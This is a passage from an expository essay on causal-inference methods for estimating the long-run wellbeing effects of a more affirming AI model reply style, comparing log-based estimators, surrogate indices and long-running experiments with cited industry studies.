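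Lewis and Syrgkanis offer two extensions for analysts who don't know which features to include. Their sparse version uses the Lasso to select from a list that can contain more features than there are users, but it can't select a feature the analyst left off the list. It works if only a few of the features matter, and the number of users it needs grows with the square of the number that matter. The error bound is inversely proportional to λ, which here measures the variation in the least varied combination of features. The feature for vulnerable users varies by only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so including it loosens the bound by a factor of more than 200. The bound can also grow exponentially with the number of weeks.

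The heterogeneous version lets the coefficients be any function of a user's traits, which a random forest or a neural network could learn. This would identify the vulnerable group without the analyst having to specify it in advance, provided that the logged action varied enough among people with each set of traits. But the traits have to be fixed before the first action. If someone becomes vulnerable in the third month because she has lost her job or come to depend on the assistant, the analyst has to add that to the features by hand. The theorems for both extensions bound the estimation error but don't give a confidence interval, which is the main thing the company wanted from Corollary 9.

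Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2025) use neural networks in *DeepBlip*. They criticise dynamic DML because its original implementation uses linear models, it would need a separate network for each time step, and it cannot take in a history that grows over time. DeepBlip trains all the blips together and lets each coefficient depend on the user's whole history up to the start of the forecast. However, the estimated effect of an action in the eighth week of the forecast still can't depend on reliance that built up during the first seven. Ma and colleagues evaluated the method on clinical data, comparing fixed sequences of treatments rather than policies that respond to the patient.

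### Weighting the logged histories

The rival approach, *importance weighting*, assumes no shape for the effects. It weights each logged history by how much more or less likely that history would have been under the candidate. If the candidate in the safeguard example always endorses, each vulnerable user who was endorsed in the logs gets a weight of 50, because she had a 2% chance of being endorsed. An endorsed user from the larger group gets a weight of 2. The vulnerable group then counts for its full 5%, whether or not anyone suspected that it would respond differently. According to Lal and Chou, Netflix's platform for causal analysis of observational data uses a related method by default. It sorts the action into ranges and weights people by the inverse of their probability of being in each range.

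Over many steps the analyst has to multiply the weights together. Suppose that in each of 20 weeks the present version is affirming with probability 0.5, and the candidate with probability 0.9. An affirming week multiplies a user's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a neutral week multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight after one week is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64,

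and after 20 weeks it is 1.64 to the power 20, or about 20,000. As a rough guide, n weighted users carry as much information as n divided by this number, so a log of 100,000 users is worth about five.

Few logged users had the kind of history the candidate would produce. About 68% of users would get at least 18 affirming weeks under the candidate, compared with 0.02%, or about 20 in 100,000, under the present version. A user with ten affirming and ten neutral weeks, the most common split in the logs, gets a weight of about 0.00004.

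The usual improvement is a *doubly robust* estimator, which adds predictions to the weights. Let q(t) be the predicted final wellbeing given the history and the logged action in week t, with the candidate in charge afterwards. Let v(t) be the same prediction averaged over the actions the candidate might take in week t, and let w(t) be the product of the ratios up to that week. With m weeks and wellbeing measured only at the end, the estimate is the average of

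v(1) + Σ w(t) × ( v(t+1) − q(t) ), where v(m+1) is the observed wellbeing Y.

The estimator starts from a prediction and corrects it with weighted prediction errors. If the weights are right, this correction removes any bias in the predictions. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate as long as the predictions are right, because the errors then average out to zero.

In *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) add cross-fitting to this estimator and work out how accurate it can be. Their method, *double reinforcement learning*, reaches the parametric rate if, in every week, the product of the errors in the weights and the predictions shrinks faster than 1/√n. If the company knows the probability with which its system chose each action, the predictions only have to converge to the truth, at any speed.

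An estimator can therefore reach the parametric rate without assuming a shape for the effects. Double reinforcement learning assumes nothing about the blips, and its error shrinks at the same rate as that of dynamic DML, though it starts out larger. Lewis and Syrgkanis write that their assumptions avoid "non-parametric rates or high-variance estimation". They are right about the variance, but the phrase wrongly suggests that the parametric rate depends on those assumptions.

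In the 20-week example, suppose the predictions are perfect and chance events in the last week still move final wellbeing by a standard deviation of one point. With 100,000 users, double reinforcement learning gives a 95% interval of about ±0.87 around the effect of switching to the candidate. If each week's affirmation has the same effect on everyone, regardless of what came before, dynamic DML gives about ±0.02. Double reinforcement learning would need about 155 million users to match that.

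A better estimator would not solve this problem. Kallus and Uehara prove that when the future can depend on the whole history, the variance of any well-behaved estimator that makes no further assumptions generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the candidate and logging policies become more alike as the number of steps grows. Lewis and Syrgkanis raise a similar objection to products of ratios, and add that weighting methods typically handle only discrete actions, while their method can also handle a continuous action such as a dose or, in the company's case, a degree of affirmation.

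I would not take the width of these intervals as a simple point in favour of dynamic DML, though.

The interval of ±0.87 clearly shows that the logs can't answer the question. The narrow interval is only as accurate as the assumed shape, and in the example with the safeguard, a narrow interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. It makes sense to compute both. If they agree, the company learns little, because the wide interval would include almost any plausible answer. If they disagree, and the logs record everything that influenced the replies, the assumed shape is probably wrong.

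Recommender researchers have begun to use the sequential version of these methods. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, apply a doubly robust estimator to sessions of music recommendations from Yambda-5B, a large public dataset. They know of no earlier recommender work that used one for more than a single step. They didn't know the logging probabilities, so they trained a model to estimate them, which can bias the weights. Their outcome was likes plus a small amount for how much of each track people played. This problem is much easier than the company's, because sessions are short and every track comes with feedback.

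A company will usually want to compare several candidate policies, such as five versions of the safeguard. *Smooth Multi-Policy Causal Effect Estimation in Longitudinal Settings* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting separate prediction models for each policy adds avoidable error. Even two policies that always act identically will generally get different estimates, because each set of models starts from different random values and makes slightly different mistakes. Chen and colleagues instead train one model that takes a description of the policy as an input. On partly simulated hospital data, this reduced the error substantially, most of all for policies that were nearly alike.

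### Comparing states instead of histories

The weights grow very large because they compare whole histories, but many different histories can leave a user in the same state. If only the current state affects what happens next, we can instead divide how often users reach that state and receive a given action under the candidate policy by how often they do under the logging policy. This single *state density ratio* replaces the product of 20 ratios.

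In the reliance model from the previous section, with a noise variance of 1, raising the probability of an affirming week from 0.5 to 0.9 increases average reliance by about one point after 20 weeks. People's reliance varies by more than that for other reasons, so the distributions of reliance under the two versions largely overlap. The average squared ratio for reliance and action together is about 2.3, compared with an average squared weight of about 20,000 for whole histories. By the same rough guide, 100,000 users now give an effective sample size of more than 40,000.

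Kallus and Uehara prove that under the Markov property, the variance need grow only polynomially with the number of steps. A reliance score alone probably doesn't satisfy this property. One user may have a score of 2 after a bad week, and another may have the same score after six months in which she stopped calling her friends. If losing those friendships affects how she does later, the analyst has to add that loss to the state.

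Putting a user's entire history into the state guarantees the Markov property, but so few users share a history that the analyst gains nothing. Kallus and Uehara show that the state density ratio then equals the product of weights it was meant to replace.

For very long horizons, Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, also assume that the process works the same way at every step. For an assistant, this means that a user in a given state responds to an affirming reply in her sixth month just as she would have in her first. The assumption fails if the novelty wears off, unless the state records how long she has been using the assistant. When it holds, the analyst can pool all the weeks and compare how much time users spend in each state under the two policies. If the influence of the starting state also fades quickly enough, each extra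 week of data adds information, much as extra users do. Kallus and Uehara show that without these assumptions, evaluation over an unlimited horizon is possible in general only when the candidate is close enough to the logging policy.

The same assumptions allow estimates for particular kinds of user. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating a policy's long-run outcome for people who start in a given state and receive a given action. The method is doubly robust and Neyman-orthogonal, and in large samples it performs as well as if the analyst knew the true nuisance functions. Unlike the heterogeneous version of dynamic DML, it can use a state that earlier actions have changed. It could therefore reveal harm from the candidate policy to people who have already become reliant, even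 if the average looks harmless. The evidence for the method so far consists of theorems and numerical experiments.

### Small changes to the present version

Another way to avoid exploding weights is to evaluate a smaller change to the policy. Lai and Wager (2026), in *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness*, estimate the *infinitesimal policy effect*. This is the slope of the long-run outcome, measured at the current policy, as the policy moves in a chosen direction, such as making every reply a little more affirming.

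A small change to a product of 20 ratios is approximately the sum of 20 small changes, one for each ratio, so the weights add across weeks instead of multiplying. If the present version tosses a coin each week to choose between affirming and neutral, an affirming week gets a weight of +2 and a neutral week −2. The estimator multiplies each week's weight by the outcomes that follow and adds the results. It also uses predictions to reduce noise, as other doubly robust methods do.

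Lai and Wager prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal and converges at the parametric rate. If the weekly weights stay bounded, its variance grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps. They need only sequential exogeneity given the recorded history, not the Markov property. In one of their simulations, shoppers judge a price against the prices they remember, a reference point that the analyst never observes. The user who finds her sister tiring compared with the assistant has a similar hidden reference point. The predictions get harder over a long period, though, because the history they use keeps growing.

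In the 20-week example with 100,000 users, the method would estimate the effect of raising the probability of an affirming week from 50% to 55% to within about ±0.003. Ordinary weighting also works for a change this small, since the average squared weight is only 1.22. To estimate the effect of raising the probability to 90%, the company could multiply the slope by 40 percentage points, which gives an interval of about ±0.02. Dynamic DML gave the same interval because the two calculations are identical for these logs. Assuming that an affirming week always has the same effect amounts to extending the slope at 50% in a straight line to 90%.

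If harm appears only after 18 affirming weeks out of 20, the slope at 50% will hardly show it. The company could instead move toward 90% in stages, estimating the slope again from new logs at each one. At 70%, about 3.5% of users would have at least 18 affirming weeks, compared with 0.02% at 50%, so this kind of harm would start to show well before the company reached 90%. But each stage would take another 20 weeks and expose its users to more of the style that the company is worried about.

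## The case for projecting long-run effects from short experiments

A short experiment with the candidate policy avoids two problems with relying on logs alone. If the company gives the more affirming style to a random group of users for four weeks, divorces will be about equally common in that group and in the control group, whether or not anyone records them. The experiment also tests the whole new version, including replies that the current version never gives, while the logs can only show the effect of a feature that both versions share. But the company has to expose some users to the new style for a month and predict the other five months with a model.

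### The surrogate index

The usual model is the surrogate index of Athey and colleagues, which works in three steps:

1. In old data, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from short-run measures. The company could predict wellbeing at six months from a user's first questionnaire score, how often she came back in the first month, and how many of her conversations were about relationships.
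2. Run the short experiment. For every user in both groups, put her measures from that month into the model to predict her wellbeing at six months.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the average for the group with the new style. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Any machine learning method can be used for the first step, and the old data don't have to contain the new style. Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, warn that the standard confidence interval in the third step leaves out the error from fitting the model in the first step. They also give a doubly robust version that accounts for this error, using weights that adjust for differences between the old data and the experiment.

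The index relies on three assumptions. One is *full mediation*, also called surrogacy, which means that the whole effect passes through the short-run measures. If the new style also leads people to see less of their friends, and none of the measures reflects this, the index will miss the harm.

There must also be *no confounding* between the short-run measures and the outcome. Suppose people with more free time visit the assistant more often and also feel better, so in the old data each extra weekly visit goes with 0.05 points more wellbeing. If the new style adds two visits a week because people come to rely on it, the index will predict a gain of 0.10 points, even if those visits harm them. The experiment can't correct this, because it randomises the reply style, not the number of visits.

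*Comparability* means that the short-run measures predict the outcome the same way in the old data and the experiment. A model fitted to last year's users, many of them programmers, may not predict outcomes well for the teenagers who joined this spring.

### Removing the effect of later replies

In the old data, the old version kept replying after the first month, and those later replies also affected how users felt at six months. Battocchi and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a firm that offers its customers incentives. A customer who gets one this month is likely to get another soon. The later incentives raise her spending, but in the index this increase is attributed to the early signs of growth, so the index overstates the effect of a single incentive.

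The same thing can happen in the invented example about reliance, where four weeks of the new style raise a user's reliance by about 1.48 points. Suppose the company uses the index to predict the resulting change in her wellbeing in week 8. The prediction depends on how the old version responded to reliance, even if the new style and the experiment stay the same. If the old version's replies didn't depend on reliance, the predicted change would be −0.23. If the old version became more affirming by 0.2 for each point of reliance, it would be −0.30, because reliant users in the old data went on to get more of the replies that made them reliant. If a safeguard made the old version less affirming by the same amount, it would be −0.16.

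Battocchi and colleagues work out the bias in a linear model with two periods. As before, A is a treatment's effect on the state (here the short-run measure), B the share of the state that carries over, and μ the state's effect on the outcome. The true effect of one treatment on the total outcome is μ(1 + B)A. The surrogate index instead converges to

μ(1 + B)A + μA(kr + dA).

Here k is how much one treatment directly raises the next, d is how strongly the next treatment responds to the short-run measure, and r is the share of the variation in the current treatment that the measure predicts. The extra term is zero if the old policy's treatments depended on neither earlier treatments nor the measure.

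They remove this bias by adjusting the outcome in the old data before fitting the index. Lewis and Syrgkanis's Dynamic DML estimates the effect of each later treatment, and the analyst subtracts these effects from every customer's long-run outcome. An index fitted to the adjusted outcome predicts the long-run outcome with no further treatment. The analyst can apply it to a new treatment with a different A, provided that B and μ are the same as in the old data.

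Battocchi and colleagues tested this on simulated data based on three years of records from a large corporation that invests in customer incentives. They generated 100 datasets for each sample size and estimated the effects of three treatments on an outcome summed over four or eight periods. The ordinary surrogate index substantially overestimated the effects, as did a regression on the true long-run outcome that ignored later treatments. The adjusted index was about as accurate as dynamic DML applied to the long-run outcomes themselves, and it did equally well for a treatment that appeared only in the short-term data. The results are presented in a chart of errors, without an exact figure for the improvement. The simulated customers also followed linear equations, as the method assumes.

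### Exposure that continues after the test

The prediction of −0.23 applies to users who get the new style for four weeks and the old one afterwards. But a company that releases the new style will normally keep it. In the invented example, eight unbroken weeks of the new style lower wellbeing by 0.49, about twice the predicted loss. In week 26, the true effect is −0.65, but the index predicts −0.004 because nearly all the reliance from the first four weeks would have faded by then.

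*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that this is a general problem. A surrogate index captures the effect of a treatment only up to when the company measures the surrogate. After that, the prediction comes from old data, in which nobody received the new treatment. It therefore leaves out how continued treatment changes the user's state, and how treatment affects the outcome of a user already in a given state. Measuring the surrogate later would help, but would require a longer experiment.

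If effects are linear, the company can correct the prediction by estimating the later effects of one affirming week and adding up those effects across weeks, as dynamic DML does. Tran and colleagues' method doesn't need linear effects and uses only the short experiment. It needs each user's state at the start and end of the period, the version she received and her outcome in that period. Some users in the experiment will already rely heavily on the assistant, and the method uses their data to estimate what another affirming week does to people like them. It then uses that estimate to predict the later weeks of users who start with little reliance and become reliant under the new style.

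Like the long-horizon methods for logs, this requires the Markov property and *stationarity*, the assumption that users in a given state respond the same way in month six as in month one. Outside events may still shift everyone's wellbeing, as long as they affect both groups equally. The experiment also has to include people in every relevant state, so a company that tests the new style only on new users can't learn how it affects reliant ones.

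The predictions come from a *Q function*, which gives the total future outcome for a user in state s who receives action a now:

q(s, a) = E[ y | s, a ] + γ E[ q(s′, a′) ].

Here y is the outcome in this period, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy then takes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. A company worried about month six needs a γ close to 1, or the pleasant first weeks will dominate the total. The method also estimates a state density ratio, using data from the experiment in place of the logs. Tran and colleagues combine the two estimates using Kallus and Uehara's double reinforcement learning.

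They tested the method on a simulated streaming service, where the state was how long a member had subscribed and the outcome was subscription revenue. The treatment lasted between 1 and 120 periods and raised both. With data from only two periods, the method's estimates matched the true effect across this range. A surrogate index with the same data gave the same estimate for every treatment length, which was right only for a single-period treatment. The index matched the true effects of longer treatments only when it used surrogates measured until each treatment ended.

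A second test used a simulator of patients with sepsis that scored discharge as +1 and death as −1. The estimates for ventilation, with or without antibiotics, were mostly close to the truth but were less accurate for short treatments. The method simplifies the calculation by replacing a treatment of fixed length with one that patients receive at random in each period, and this approximation is poor when the treatment is short.

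Tran and colleagues also used the streaming simulation to test what happens when the recorded state is incomplete. They added a hidden state and varied how much the next recorded state depended on it. As this dependence grew, the bias became severe. The model could no longer predict how members' states would change, so it predicted states closer to the average and underestimated the effect of the treatment.

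For the company, this kind of error could hide the harm completely. Suppose, in another invented example, that each affirming week raises the user's wellbeing by 0.10 straight away but reduces her contact with friends by 0.1 units. A week later, 95% of any lost contact is still missing, and each missing unit lowers her wellbeing by 0.30. If the company doesn't record contact with friends, the first week shows a gain of 0.10 and the recorded state shows no change. The method would therefore predict a gain of 0.10 in every later week, but by week 26 the true effect would be −0.33.

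### Forecasts checked against two long experiments

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, tested a similar method on two long experiments at WeChat, the Chinese social platform. They used only the first weeks of each experiment to forecast the rest, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The outcome measured was the number of days per week a person used WeChat's search function.

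The method fits separate linear models for the treatment and control groups. Each model predicts next week's user behaviour from five measures in earlier weeks, including the outcome itself. The analyst then feeds the predictions back into the model to predict the following week, and repeats this for later weeks. Because the treatment group's model is fitted to data from people who are receiving the treatment, its forecast includes the effect of continued exposure.

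The first experiment lasted seven weeks and had about 1.3 million users. It added recently used mini-programs, which are small apps inside WeChat, to the search history. The effect rose sharply at first and then levelled off. From two weeks of data, the model forecast an effect of 1.347 in week 7, and the true effect was 1.278. The second experiment showed hot topics in the search box to half of 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. Its effect fluctuated without a clear trend for seven weeks and declined steadily after the eighth, and WeChat decided not to launch the feature.

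Huang and colleagues compared their forecasts with *constant extrapolation*, which simply assumes that the average effect so far will continue:

| Experiment | Weeks of data used | Bias, surrogate model | Bias, constant | Mean squared error, surrogate model | Mean squared error, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search history | 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| Search history | 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
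| Search history | 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Hot topics | 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Hot topics | 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Hot topics | 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The surrogate model had less bias than constant extrapolation in all six comparisons, but its mean squared error, which also counts random error, was higher in five. Huang and colleagues summarise their results as a 59.8% reduction in bias without an increase in mean squared error. That holds against their other baseline, a standard time-series model, but mostly not against constant extrapolation. They consider the extra variance acceptable because the model gets the trend right. This seems reasonable for a company looking for delayed harm, since constant extrapolation can never predict that a good early effect will turn bad. But the company would have to expect noisy forecasts even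 with more than a million users.

The noise builds up because each week's prediction depends on the previous one. In the reliance example, 80% of a user's reliance carries over from week to week, and the effect in week 26 is −0.65. If the company estimated this share at 85%, it would predict −0.88, and if it estimated 70%, it would predict −0.40. Both forecasts would still have the right sign.

The hot-topics experiment is the closer parallel to sustained harm, because its early results gave no sign of the later decline. But the forecasts in the table use at least eight weeks of its data, so they start around when the decline began. They are therefore weak evidence that a company could have foreseen the decline from the first two or three weeks.

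### Doing without full mediation

*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines short-run measures with the weighting methods used on logs. It splits the expected long-run outcome into a *surrogate effect*, the part that short-run responses predict, and an *action effect*, the part that still depends on the action among users with the same short-run responses. Assuming full mediation means assuming that the action effect is zero.

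They estimate the surrogate effect by weighting users according to their short-run responses instead of the actions they received. In the safeguard example, weighting by actions gave some users a weight of 50. Weights based on responses can be much smaller, which makes the estimate much less noisy. If 20% of users return the next day under the old version and 30% under the candidate, the weights are 1.5 for users who return and 0.875 for those who don't. They estimate the action effect with a regression on the logged data.

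The estimate is unbiased if full mediation holds, or if the regression correctly estimates how the long-run outcome differs between actions among users with the same short-run responses. In the company's case, that difference may be the harm itself. Two users may both return the next day, one to finish a recipe and the other because she no longer wants to talk to her sister. The regression has to separate the effect of the affirming reply from all other differences between these users, so confounding in the logs becomes a problem again.

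Saito and colleagues report that their method beat existing ones on synthetic data, especially when full mediation failed badly and the long-run outcome was noisy. It also estimated the long-run results of real algorithms more accurately than the other methods that don't require a long experiment, in a test on data from large A/B tests at a music streaming service. However, their model has a single action followed by a long-run outcome, so it doesn't describe how six months of replies build on each other.

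A company that has already run many long experiments can also use them to predict the long-run effect of a new one. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) treat each past experiment as one data point in an "experiment reservoir". Their data come from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery platform, each with several metrics. For a new experiment, they find the past ones whose daily effects over the first 20 days were most similar. They then fit a regression on those experiments to predict the effect on day 55 from the early effects. If users in the past experiments stayed on the tested version throughout, the regression already includes the effect of continued exposure and doesn't need to assume full mediation.

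The DoorDash data also cast doubt on the surrogate index. If its assumptions held and the relationships were linear, the same equation should predict both the later level of a metric in the control group and the later size of a treatment effect. Hartog and colleagues tested this and rejected it (p = 0.000023). They also found that similar experiments followed different trends from the rest, with a statistically significant difference in about 77% of roughly 1,000 tests. This supports using only the closest matches.

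Hartog and colleagues report that their method improved on versions of the surrogate index that use only daily averages. They couldn't compare it with the surrogate index itself, which needs data on individual users. Because the method matches on early effects, it can miss sustained harm that starts late: if a new style does no damage until the second month, its first 20 days will look like those of many harmless changes, and the method will wrongly predict that it is harmless.

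### Outcomes in these tests

These studies tested their methods on records of corporate customers, simulated subscription revenue, days of searching, long-run results at a music service and metrics from a delivery platform. The only test with a health outcome used the sepsis simulator rather than real patients. None of the studies shows that anyone can predict how people will feel in six months.

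Wellbeing is also harder to project because companies measure it less often. WeChat could see every week which of more than a million people had used search. The company's questionnaire is monthly, so a four-week experiment would give it about one score per person. To use an experiment reservoir, the company would need dozens of past experiments that lasted for months and included the questionnaire.

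Still, one score per person can be very useful if the company asks at the right time. In the reliance example, wellbeing is 0.10 higher in the first week of the new style and 0.27 lower in the fourth. If 5,000 people in each group answered at the end of week 4, and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the difference between groups would be about ±0.04. The company would see the harm without any projection, but only because the harm in this example starts within the month.

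## The case for long-running experiments

If the new style does no damage until the fourth month, a questionnaire at the end of the first month will miss it, and a forecast from that month's data may miss it too. The company could leave the experiment running and ask people how they are after six months. It would not have to assume anything about the shape of the effect or the path it takes, because people are assigned the new style at random and the questionnaire measures the outcome directly.

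Sigerson and colleagues report broad support for long-running experiments among the 26 industry and university experts at their workshop. They don't recommend one for every change, because platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically for three days to three months, and couldn't run them all for half a year. But they argue that a company can't find out whether its short-term measures predict long-term outcomes without running some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful for this.

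### Learning the link from experiments

The participants also preferred to learn the link between short-term and long-term outcomes from past experiments, because they expected confounding in ordinary user data. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The confidence interval around a surrogate index does not account for this bias.

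To learn the link from experiments, an analyst can treat each one as a data point in a regression, as Hartog and colleagues did. This regression can bring the confounding back when the effects are small. In an earlier example, each extra weekly visit went with 0.05 points more wellbeing, only because people with free time visited more and also felt better. Suppose that visits caused by a change to the assistant actually lower wellbeing by 0.10 each. In any one experiment, chance may put more people with free time in one group, which will then have both more visits and higher wellbeing. If such chance differences make up two thirds of the variation in the estimated effects on visits, the regression gives a slope of

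(1/3) × (−0.10) + (2/3) × 0.05 = 0,

and the harm disappears. One remedy that Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's users at random, then estimate the effect on visits from one half and the effect on wellbeing from the other. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so in this example the slope becomes −0.02. That is still too small, because noise in the visit effects dilutes it, but it has the right sign.

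The analyst needs at least as many long experiments as there are short-term measures in the index, and many organisations have too few. The experiments should also be of the same kind as the new one. One participant gave the example of a company that learns from past tests that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then starts sending people a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 in the same way.

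### How often effects change sign

Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that reversals are less common than the published literature suggests because they are more interesting to publish. If the participants are right, the company has less reason to wait six months.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested whether early results can predict longer-term effects. They used 200 experiments with Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with a control. For each version, they measured the average effect over 63 days and predicted it from the first 14 days, using only the daily values of the same outcome. The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

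That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "no significant effect" over 63 days would have been right for about 79% of the versions. It is more informative to look at the versions worth launching, meaning those with a significant positive effect. The predictions identified 65% of these, and 79% of the positive predictions were correct. No version predicted to be positive turned out to be significantly negative.

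The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so it is more likely to agree with the 14-day result. It can also hide a reversal. Suppose a change raises the outcome by 0.10 a day for two weeks, then lowers it by 0.02 a day for the next seven weeks. The 63-day average is about +0.007, even though the change does harm in seven of the nine weeks.

Microsoft's experience was similar to Netflix's. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, looked for experiments in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as the novelty wore off or people got used to the change. They found none, and significant effects more often grew in their original direction. But a test that ends early would miss a late reversal, and Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2019 report, covering 13 organisations, that most experiments last two weeks or less. They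 also say that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

Even without a reversal, a short test can miss most of an effect. According to the workshop's participants, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test shows about 28% of it and a six-month test about 98%. A company could easily mistake the early part of a serious decline in users for noise.

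### Reversals after changes in quality

Participants had seen reversals mainly in pricing, aggressive charging in games, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. The last is closest to the company's problem, since a more affirming reply may please the user and still be worse.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for low-quality posts | After 1 month, impressions up about 0.4% | After 2 years, lower overall activity |
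| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After 1 year, time spent above the control group's |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time above the holdout's |
| Bing used a worse ranking algorithm | For 3 days, more sessions per user | After almost 2 weeks, significantly fewer sessions |

The first of these was Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout". A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group of users that a company keeps on an older or different version for a long time, for comparison. Facebook ranked this group's feed with fewer of the terms that measure quality, and removing the terms aimed at clickbait and ad farms made the most difference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes the one-month result from an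 internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a book, and gives no figure for the later decline. The YouTube numbers also come from a book, which quotes someone from the company. These cases show that reversals happen, but too little is public to say much about their size.

The Bing experiment is much better documented. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, enrolled 2.2 million people for 47 days in 2011 and gave about half of them results from an older algorithm. On the first day, these users made over 2% more distinct queries per session because they had to search harder for the same things. Their session count rose for three days and then gradually fell. Song and colleagues also followed about 5,000 users who first met clearly worse results after the third week. Their daily sessions fell by about 5% within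 days and later by as much as 20%.

The early rise in sessions was not statistically significant, so this case fits Microsoft's finding that significant effects don't reverse. Kohavi and colleagues explain that results from the first few days often seem to show a trend even when both groups have the same version. The company should therefore be as cautious about an early decline in wellbeing as about an early gain.

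### Engagement and wellbeing

All the outcomes in the table measure activity. They reversed because people eventually noticed that the product was worse and used it less. The user who brings every quarrel to the assistant may never notice a problem or use it less, because she likes its replies and blames her sister for the quarrels.

Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* distinguishes low-quality content such as clickbait, which tends to drive people away eventually, from "sensitive" content, including hate speech and partisan posts, which often keeps them coming back. A platform could test sensitive content for two years and see only rising retention. In the invented reliance example, too, engagement kept rising while wellbeing fell. So even if activity almost never reverses, we can't infer from that how often wellbeing does.

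A company's chosen long-term goal may also fail to reveal harm to users. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave Bing's users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Both measures were close to Bing's main business goals at the time.

Few long experiments have measured wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move wellbeing and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had its new ranking and those held out from it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect, partly because an average change of 1% may be a 10%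 change for a tenth of users. Randomised trials of assistants do ask people how they feel, but the trial described earlier lasted only three weeks.

### Exposing people to the suspected harm

Detecting small effects requires large experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the company needs about 6,300 questionnaire answers from each group. If one user in 20 answers, it has to give the new style to about 125,000 people. It can halve this number by making the control group very large, which exposes no one else to the new style because those users keep the current version. But if the loss falls entirely on a vulnerable 5% of users, at 0.3 standard deviations each, the average difference is 0.015 standard deviations. The company would then have to give the new style to about 700,000 people even with the larger control group, unless it can identify the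 vulnerable users and analyse them separately.

Running the experiment longer doesn't necessarily reduce these numbers. Kohavi and colleagues found that for some measures, including sessions per user, the confidence interval for the percentage effect hardly narrows over time, because differences between users grow as fast as the data. The main reason to wait is to catch delayed effects, and to measure them more precisely, the company needs more users in the experiment.

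Those people would receive a style that the company suspects of harming them. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes how Meta limits itself in a similar situation. To measure how well its enforcement works, Meta leaves a small share of rule-breaking content in place for up to seven days, but never severe violations such as child exploitative imagery. The policy covers content that breaks Meta's rules, so it would not apply to an assistant's tone. A seven-day limit would also end the company's experiment too soon, since in the reliance example the new style still looks beneficial after one week.

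Stopping an experiment doesn't immediately undo its effects. A bug gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later.

Still, a small experiment is safer than an ordinary launch with a holdout. If the company has ten million users and launches the new style to all but 1%, 9.9 million people receive it for six months while the company waits for the result. An experiment on 125,000 people would provide the answer with far less harm. But the experiment is hard to justify if the logs already strongly suggest that the style is harmful, because the company would be exposing people mainly to confirm what it has good reason to believe.

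### An assistant that keeps changing

The company may have replaced the version it tested by the time the six-month result arrives. Sigerson and colleagues point out that developers keep improving the treatment during many long experiments, so the result reflects a sequence of versions. A system that learns from its users can also change without anyone editing it. If it learns from both the treated and control groups, the control group's data affect what the treated group receives. Separating the two groups' data avoids this, but can make the experiment unlike the eventual launch.

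Suppose the company softens the affirming style in month two and adds a safeguard in month four. Comparing the two groups in month six gives the combined effect of all three stages, but doesn't show whether the final version would be safe if used from the start. Sigerson and colleagues leave open how to separate the effects of such refinements. The company could make this easier by randomly assigning each refinement among the users in the experiment. Sequential exogeneity would then hold by design, and dynamic DML could estimate each change's effect on wellbeing in month six if its assumptions about the shape of the effects are right.

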